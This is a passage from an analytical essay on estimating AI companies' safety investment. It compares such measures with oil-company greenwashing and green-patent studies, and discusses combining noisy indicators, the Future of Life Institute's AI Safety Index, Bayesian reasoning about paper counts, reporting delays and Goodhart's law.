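| Years with published clean energy spending, out of 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean energy as share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Over 2% | 1.33% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |

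The measures rank the companies in the same order. BP and Shell wrote more about clean energy than the two American companies, and they also pledged more and spent more. With only four companies, this could be chance, but it suggests that green language at least partly reflected what the companies did.

How much BP changed depends on the measure. Mentions of climate change terms in its annual report rose from 22 to 326. By 2019 its renewable generating capacity had reached about 2,000 megawatts, equivalent to around two large gas-fired power plants. The share of its capital spending that went to oil and gas extraction rose from about 50 percent in 2018 to 67 percent in 2020, while it was making its most ambitious pledges. In 2019 BP wrote of reducing fossil fuel investment, and in the same year it gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration.

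Pledges were also poor guides to spending. Shell promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but the only annual figure it published was $0.9 billion, for 2020. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of the pledge, which is true of the upper end of the range, but it is only $0.1 billion below the lower end. The size of the shortfall depends partly on how one reads the pledge, as it does with OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute.

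Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing are well-founded. That seems fair for the whole period, but their data are a weaker test of the latest pledges. Their figures for clean energy's share of capital spending stop in September 2018, while many of BP's and Shell's strongest pledges came in 2019 and 2020. Building a wind farm takes years, so even a sincere pledge from 2020 would hardly have affected the data.

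ExxonMobil's results show how easily a word count can mislead. Except in 2020, the company's reports in the study were short summaries, which made climate terms look more frequent as a share of the total. Its score fell in 2020, when Li and colleagues had a full report to count. ExxonMobil was also the only one of the four companies whose oil and gas production fell consistently, from a peak in 2011. Li and colleagues attributed that decline to the market, so production figures alone could have wrongly suggested that the company was leading the move away from fossil fuels.

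Together, the two studies show that ExxonMobil is among the top 50 holders of green patents, yet put about 0.2 percent of its capital spending into clean energy and generated no clean electricity between 2009 and 2019. Both findings can be accurate, because research costs less than building power plants, and some of the patents may cover carbon capture or efficiency. A company's patents can show what it has researched without showing whether it has used the results. An AI company could similarly publish excellent research on monitoring its models and spend very little on running the monitors.

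### What carries over to AI safety

The lesson that applies best to AI companies is that a firm may spend money on research without reporting it. If an AI company publishes no safety budget but its staff write safety papers, it clearly invests something in safety, just as a firm with patents and a blank R&D line probably does research. The 10.5 percent figure doesn't apply to AI companies, because it depends on how readily ordinary listed firms patent and on the accounting rules they follow.

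The comparison with green patents applies less well to AI safety. Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen used official patent classes, but safety patents have no such classes, so analysts lack a common list from which to argue about what to remove. They would also face similar disputes about classification. Carbon capture reduces emissions and may also help an oil company stay in business, so it is as hard to classify as training on human feedback.

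Climate researchers also have better ways to check their conclusions. They can compare patents with tonnes of carbon dioxide, and outside databases list each company's generating capacity. AI safety has no agreed unit of harm avoided, and outsiders can't count a company's safeguards in the same way. The green patent data cover four decades, whereas Anthropic was founded in 2021, so there has been little time to see whether safety pledges lead to spending.

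Listed firms publish audited R&D totals, while many AI developers have been private. More of them may go public, but the oil companies' record suggests that this won't be enough to reveal safety spending. All four were listed and published audited accounts every year of the study, yet none consistently published its clean energy spending. Investors could see total capital spending but not how much of it was clean. Anthropic's securities filing also seems not to report safety spending separately, and this probably won't change unless a regulator or large investors ask for the figure.

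Outside checks may eventually improve what AI companies report, as new auditors did for some of the firms in Koh and Reeb's study. The first change in the figures would then be hard to interpret. If a company reported using 6 percent of its compute for safety one year and 9 percent the next, after outside evaluators had started to review how it classified that compute, the increase might come entirely from better reporting. The company could check this by recalculating the first year's figure with the new method.

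## Combining several imperfect measures into one estimate

Patents, papers, hires and self-reports each give a poor estimate of safety investment, but they go wrong in different ways, so their errors might partly cancel when combined. Economists have had mixed results combining measures of innovation, which is also hard to observe directly.

### Studies that combined measures of innovation

*Measuring innovative performance* (Hagedoorn and Cloodt, 2003) studied nearly 1,200 companies in four high-tech industries. It combined R&D inputs, patent counts, patent citations and new product announcements, and found that all four reflected a single underlying quantity, which it called innovative performance. But the measures overlapped so much that Hagedoorn and Cloodt thought future researchers might be able to use just one, and that any of the four would do.

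Kleinknecht, Van Montfort and Brouwer (2002), in *The Non-Trivial Choice between Innovation Indicators*, found nearly the opposite. In a 1992 survey of Dutch firms, they found little correlation among five measures: R&D, patent applications, total spending on innovation, and the shares of sales from imitative and from innovative products. Company size may explain some of the difference between the studies. A big company tends to have more R&D, patents and new products than a small one, but a share of sales doesn't automatically grow with the company.

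Strong agreement between measures is hard to interpret. They may agree because they all reflect what companies actually invest in safety, or because the same thing distorts them all.

In *Patent Quality and Research Productivity* (2004), Lanjouw and Schankerman estimated each patent's quality by combining four measures: how many legal claims it makes, how many earlier patents it cites, how many later patents cite it, and how many countries the owner sought protection in. The 2002 version of the paper covers just over 100,000 US patents from 1975 to 1993. Correlations between the measures were only 0.04 to 0.14. Lanjouw and Schankerman assumed that the patent's quality was the one thing the four had in common, and gave more weight to the measures that followed it most closely.

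Four measures that barely correlate can still be quite informative together. Knowing all four reduced the variance in estimated quality by 29 percent for computer patents and 84 percent for biotechnology, where the sample had only 453 patents. In the other five fields, the reduction was between 42 and 55 percent. The paper's conclusion gives a lower range, 20 to 73 percent.

Combining the four measures only works if nothing other than what is being estimated pushes them all in the same direction. Lanjouw and Schankerman found it hard to think of anything besides quality that would. But an AI company that wants to look responsible may publish more safety papers, announce more safety hires and release more figures, even if it invests no more in safety.

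In the study, combining the measures gave a better estimate of the quality of a firm's patents, but not of how much the firm had spent on R&D. R&D spending had a correlation of 0.68 with quality-adjusted patent counts, virtually the same as with plain counts. The quality index also explained none of the changes over time in a firm's patents per dollar of R&D.

### Why shared errors limit the gain

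Suppose two measures of safety effort are equally noisy, each with an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are independent, averaging removes half of the variance. If their correlation is 0.8, it removes only a tenth, and the typical error shrinks by about 5 percent. With n such measures, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, which gives these results:

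| Correlation of errors | Variance left with 2 measures | With 4 | With unlimited measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 80% |

If the measures' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, averaging in a hundred more measures of the same kind would still leave about four fifths of the error variance of a single measure.

Paper counts and hiring counts probably share many of the same errors. Both rise with company size, even if safety's share of the budget stays the same. Both also depend on how much publicity a company wants for its safety work. A company that calls its content filtering "safety" will tend to have more safety papers and more safety job titles than one that calls it "product quality". A staff count taken from the author lists of safety papers also has the same gaps as the paper count.

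Errors in patent counts are more independent, since they depend mostly on lawyers and commercial strategy. But independence doesn't help much if a measure is very noisy. If papers have an error variance of 1 and patents have an independent error variance of 9, the best weighted average gives patents a weight of 10 percent and has a variance of 0.9, only a tenth less than papers alone. A simple average of the two would have a variance of 2.5, which is much worse.

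### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to combine many measures of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

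The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. The indicators within an area had no fixed weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). Mistral came last with 0.33.

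Most of the indicators behind these grades cover conduct and policy, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers, works with the military or supports safety laws, so the grades don't measure investment. A company also gets credit for answering the survey. Published safety research is one of four indicators under existential safety. If the experts weighted those four equally, raising a company's research grade from an F to an A would add only 0.17 points to its overall score, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

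Anthropic's score has also risen much more slowly than its spending on compute. Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64 in July 2025, so its score rose by only 0.02 in a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If safety received a steady share of that spending, the amount spent on compute for safety also roughly quadrupled. The institute grades against fixed standards of good practice, so there is no reason to expect a score to rise with the budget.

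The survey asked about one direct measure of investment, the number of full-time technical safety staff. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without giving their size. The index lists no safety papers from Z.ai, so a paper count alone would have missed at least ten people, who work mainly on product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. The evidence also includes a few sums of money, such as the $7.5 million OpenAI committed to a fund for independent alignment research, but these cover only support for outsiders.

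Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly, because it gives no credit for safety controls that customers add themselves. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work.

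### How the ranking changes with the measure

The table brings together figures from the patent counts, the conference tracker, the companies' own statements and the index. The patent figures cover all kinds of AI, and Google's include the whole company.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI patent applications, 2025 | 7 | 27 | 671 |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 51 | 74 | 107 |
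| Safety papers listed in the index, 2023–May 2026 | 46 | 28 | 40 |
| Self-reported figure | About 6% of AI R&D compute | About 200 safety staff | None found |
| AI Safety Index score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Anthropic ranks last by patents and conference papers but first by the index's paper count and overall score. The two paper counts differ partly because the index includes work that wasn't presented at a conference, and partly because it lists only research relevant to extreme risks. The self-reported figures can't be ranked because one is a share of compute and the other is a number of people.

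Which company has the best average rank depends on the measures included. Across the four measures that can be ranked, Google averages 1.75, Anthropic 2 and OpenAI 2.25. Without patents, which provide very little evidence about safety, Anthropic ranks first at 1.67 and Google falls to 2. The index score is also based partly on the index's own list of papers, so an analyst who includes both counts some evidence twice.

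Dividing by company size changes the order again. The three companies don't publish comparable research budgets, so a rough substitute is the total number of generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues found, which was 62 for Anthropic, 64 for OpenAI and 969 for Google DeepMind. Dividing the conference papers by these totals gives 0.82 for Anthropic, 1.16 for OpenAI and 0.11 for Google DeepMind, which drops from first to last. OpenAI's ratio is above one, which is impossible for a true share of its papers, because the two studies cover different years and credit shared papers differently. An analyst might not notice this kind of mismatch if the ratios looked plausible.

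Company size also changes quickly. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If each company's annual number of safety papers stayed constant, Anthropic's papers per dollar of compute spending would fall by a quarter each year relative to OpenAI's.

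Dividing counts of papers and hires by company size removes one error they share but can introduce another. If an analyst underestimates a company's size in dollars by 20 percent, the company's papers per dollar and safety staff per dollar will both be 25 percent too high, and the two ratios will seem to confirm each other.

### What to conclude when safety papers double

A forecaster sees a company's safety papers double in a year. This is a realistic case, since the index lists 11 papers from Anthropic in 2024 and 20 in 2025. (Part of that rise could come from a change in who made the list, because the institute took over from an outside researcher for papers after July 2025.)

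Suppose the forecaster initially gives a 30 percent chance that the company doubled its safety effort and a 70 percent chance that effort stayed the same. If effort doubled, there is a 50 percent chance that papers would double too. If it didn't, there is a 10 percent chance that they would double anyway, through luck or better tools. By Bayes' rule, the probability that effort doubled is now:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%

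Suppose the forecaster also knows that the company loosened its publication rules that year. The chance that the number of papers would double without any extra effort rises to 40 percent, because looser rules alone could easily have doubled it. If effort did double, the chance that the number of papers would no more than double falls to 30 percent, because more effort and looser rules together would often have tripled or quadrupled it. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that the rules changed or stayed the same should average the two sets of chances.

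| | Rules unchanged | Rules loosened | Forecaster doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of papers doubling if effort doubled | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of papers doubling if effort was steady | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| **Probability that effort doubled** | **68%** | **24%** | **41%** |
| Expected effort (last year = 1) | 1.68 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Before seeing the papers, the forecaster expected effort to be 1.3 times last year's level. A doubling of papers raises that estimate by 29 percent if the rules stayed the same, but by only 8 percent if the forecaster doesn't know whether they changed. If the rules loosened, the estimate falls by 4 percent, because papers rose less than they probably would have if effort had doubled. The chances are invented, but most outsiders don't know whether the rules changed, as in the last column.

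Suppose safety hires double as well. If hires were independent of papers and three times as likely to double when effort doubled, the probability would rise from 68 to 87 percent. But if a publicity campaign could explain both increases, hires might be only 1.3 times as likely to double when effort doubled, given the rise in papers, and the probability would rise only to 74 percent.

A forecaster can look for a change in publication rules by checking a measure that the rules don't affect. Lanjouw and Schankerman used a similar method when patent citations rose after computers made it easier to find patents to cite. Using other measures, such as the number of claims in a patent, which easier searching wouldn't increase, they estimated that 16 percent of the rise came from better patents and attributed the rest to easier citing. That split is questionable, because they also estimated that one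 early citation was worth only 1.10 later ones, which seems to imply that easier citing had a small effect. The approach is still sensible. If a company's safety papers double while its safety staff and compute stay level, looser rules or better tools are a more likely explanation than extra investment.

### Combining records with different delays

Some disagreements between measures arise because the records describe different periods. Suppose a company doubles its safety team in January 2027 and the new staff finish their first project that July. If a conference takes about six months to review and present a paper, outsiders would first see the change at these times:

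| Record | First sign of the larger team |
|---|---|
| Job adverts | Autumn 2026 |
| Staff profiles | January to spring 2027 |
| Self-report | March 2027, with a two-month delay |
| Preprint or blog post | July 2027, or January 2028 after a six-month embargo |
| Conference paper | Early 2028 |
| Published patent application | January 2029 |

The two-month delay for self-reports is roughly how long Anthropic took to publish its July compute figure, according to EconoTimes. Companies can take much longer or report nothing.

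OpenAI's record in the index may be an example of such a delay. The index lists two safety papers from the company in 2023 and 12 in 2024, the year in which about half of its safety-focused staff left. Someone looking only at the papers would have thought OpenAI's safety effort was growing fast. Some of the 2024 papers probably came from work done before the departures, though the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain some of the increase.

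Delays matter more at companies that grow quickly. If Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, it rises eightfold in 18 months, so a patent application published 18 months after filing dates from when the company spent roughly an eighth as much on compute. An analyst who combines records should therefore match them by when the work happened, not by when they became public. In December 2026, for example, the analyst would compare newly published patent applications with staff profiles from the first half of 2025.

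### When companies benefit from a better score

A measure also becomes less reliable once companies gain something by scoring well on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Companies can raise a number in many ways, some of which take much less effort than doing more safety work. For example, a new research project might take half a researcher-year, while splitting an existing paper in two might take two weeks. A company that wanted ten more safety papers could get them with five researcher-years of new work or about five months of editing. Relabelling capability papers as safety papers would take even less time.

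In the forecasting example, this would make papers more likely to double without any extra effort. If that chance rose from 10 to 30 percent, the probability that effort had doubled would fall from 68 to 42 percent, even if publication rules stayed the same. The forecaster would also need to notice that incentives had changed, because the 10 percent figure would come from years when nobody was rewarding companies for their paper counts.

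The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure", and the index's web page lists ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Some of the suggested changes could be very expensive, such as Anthropic restoring its commitment to pause development, but others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, would be valuable even if they cost little. The index could therefore improve companies' behaviour while becoming a worse guide to what they spend.

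Its grading method offers some protection against gaming. The experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a company can't easily work out which of the 37 indicators would raise its score with the least effort. But outsiders also can't reproduce the scores or recalculate them using only the indicators most closely related to investment.

Companies have probably manipulated safety patents less than the other records, because hardly anyone gives companies credit for having them. If regulators or investors started to reward safety patents, companies with large patent departments could file many more within months by adding a safety check to the description of an ordinary product.
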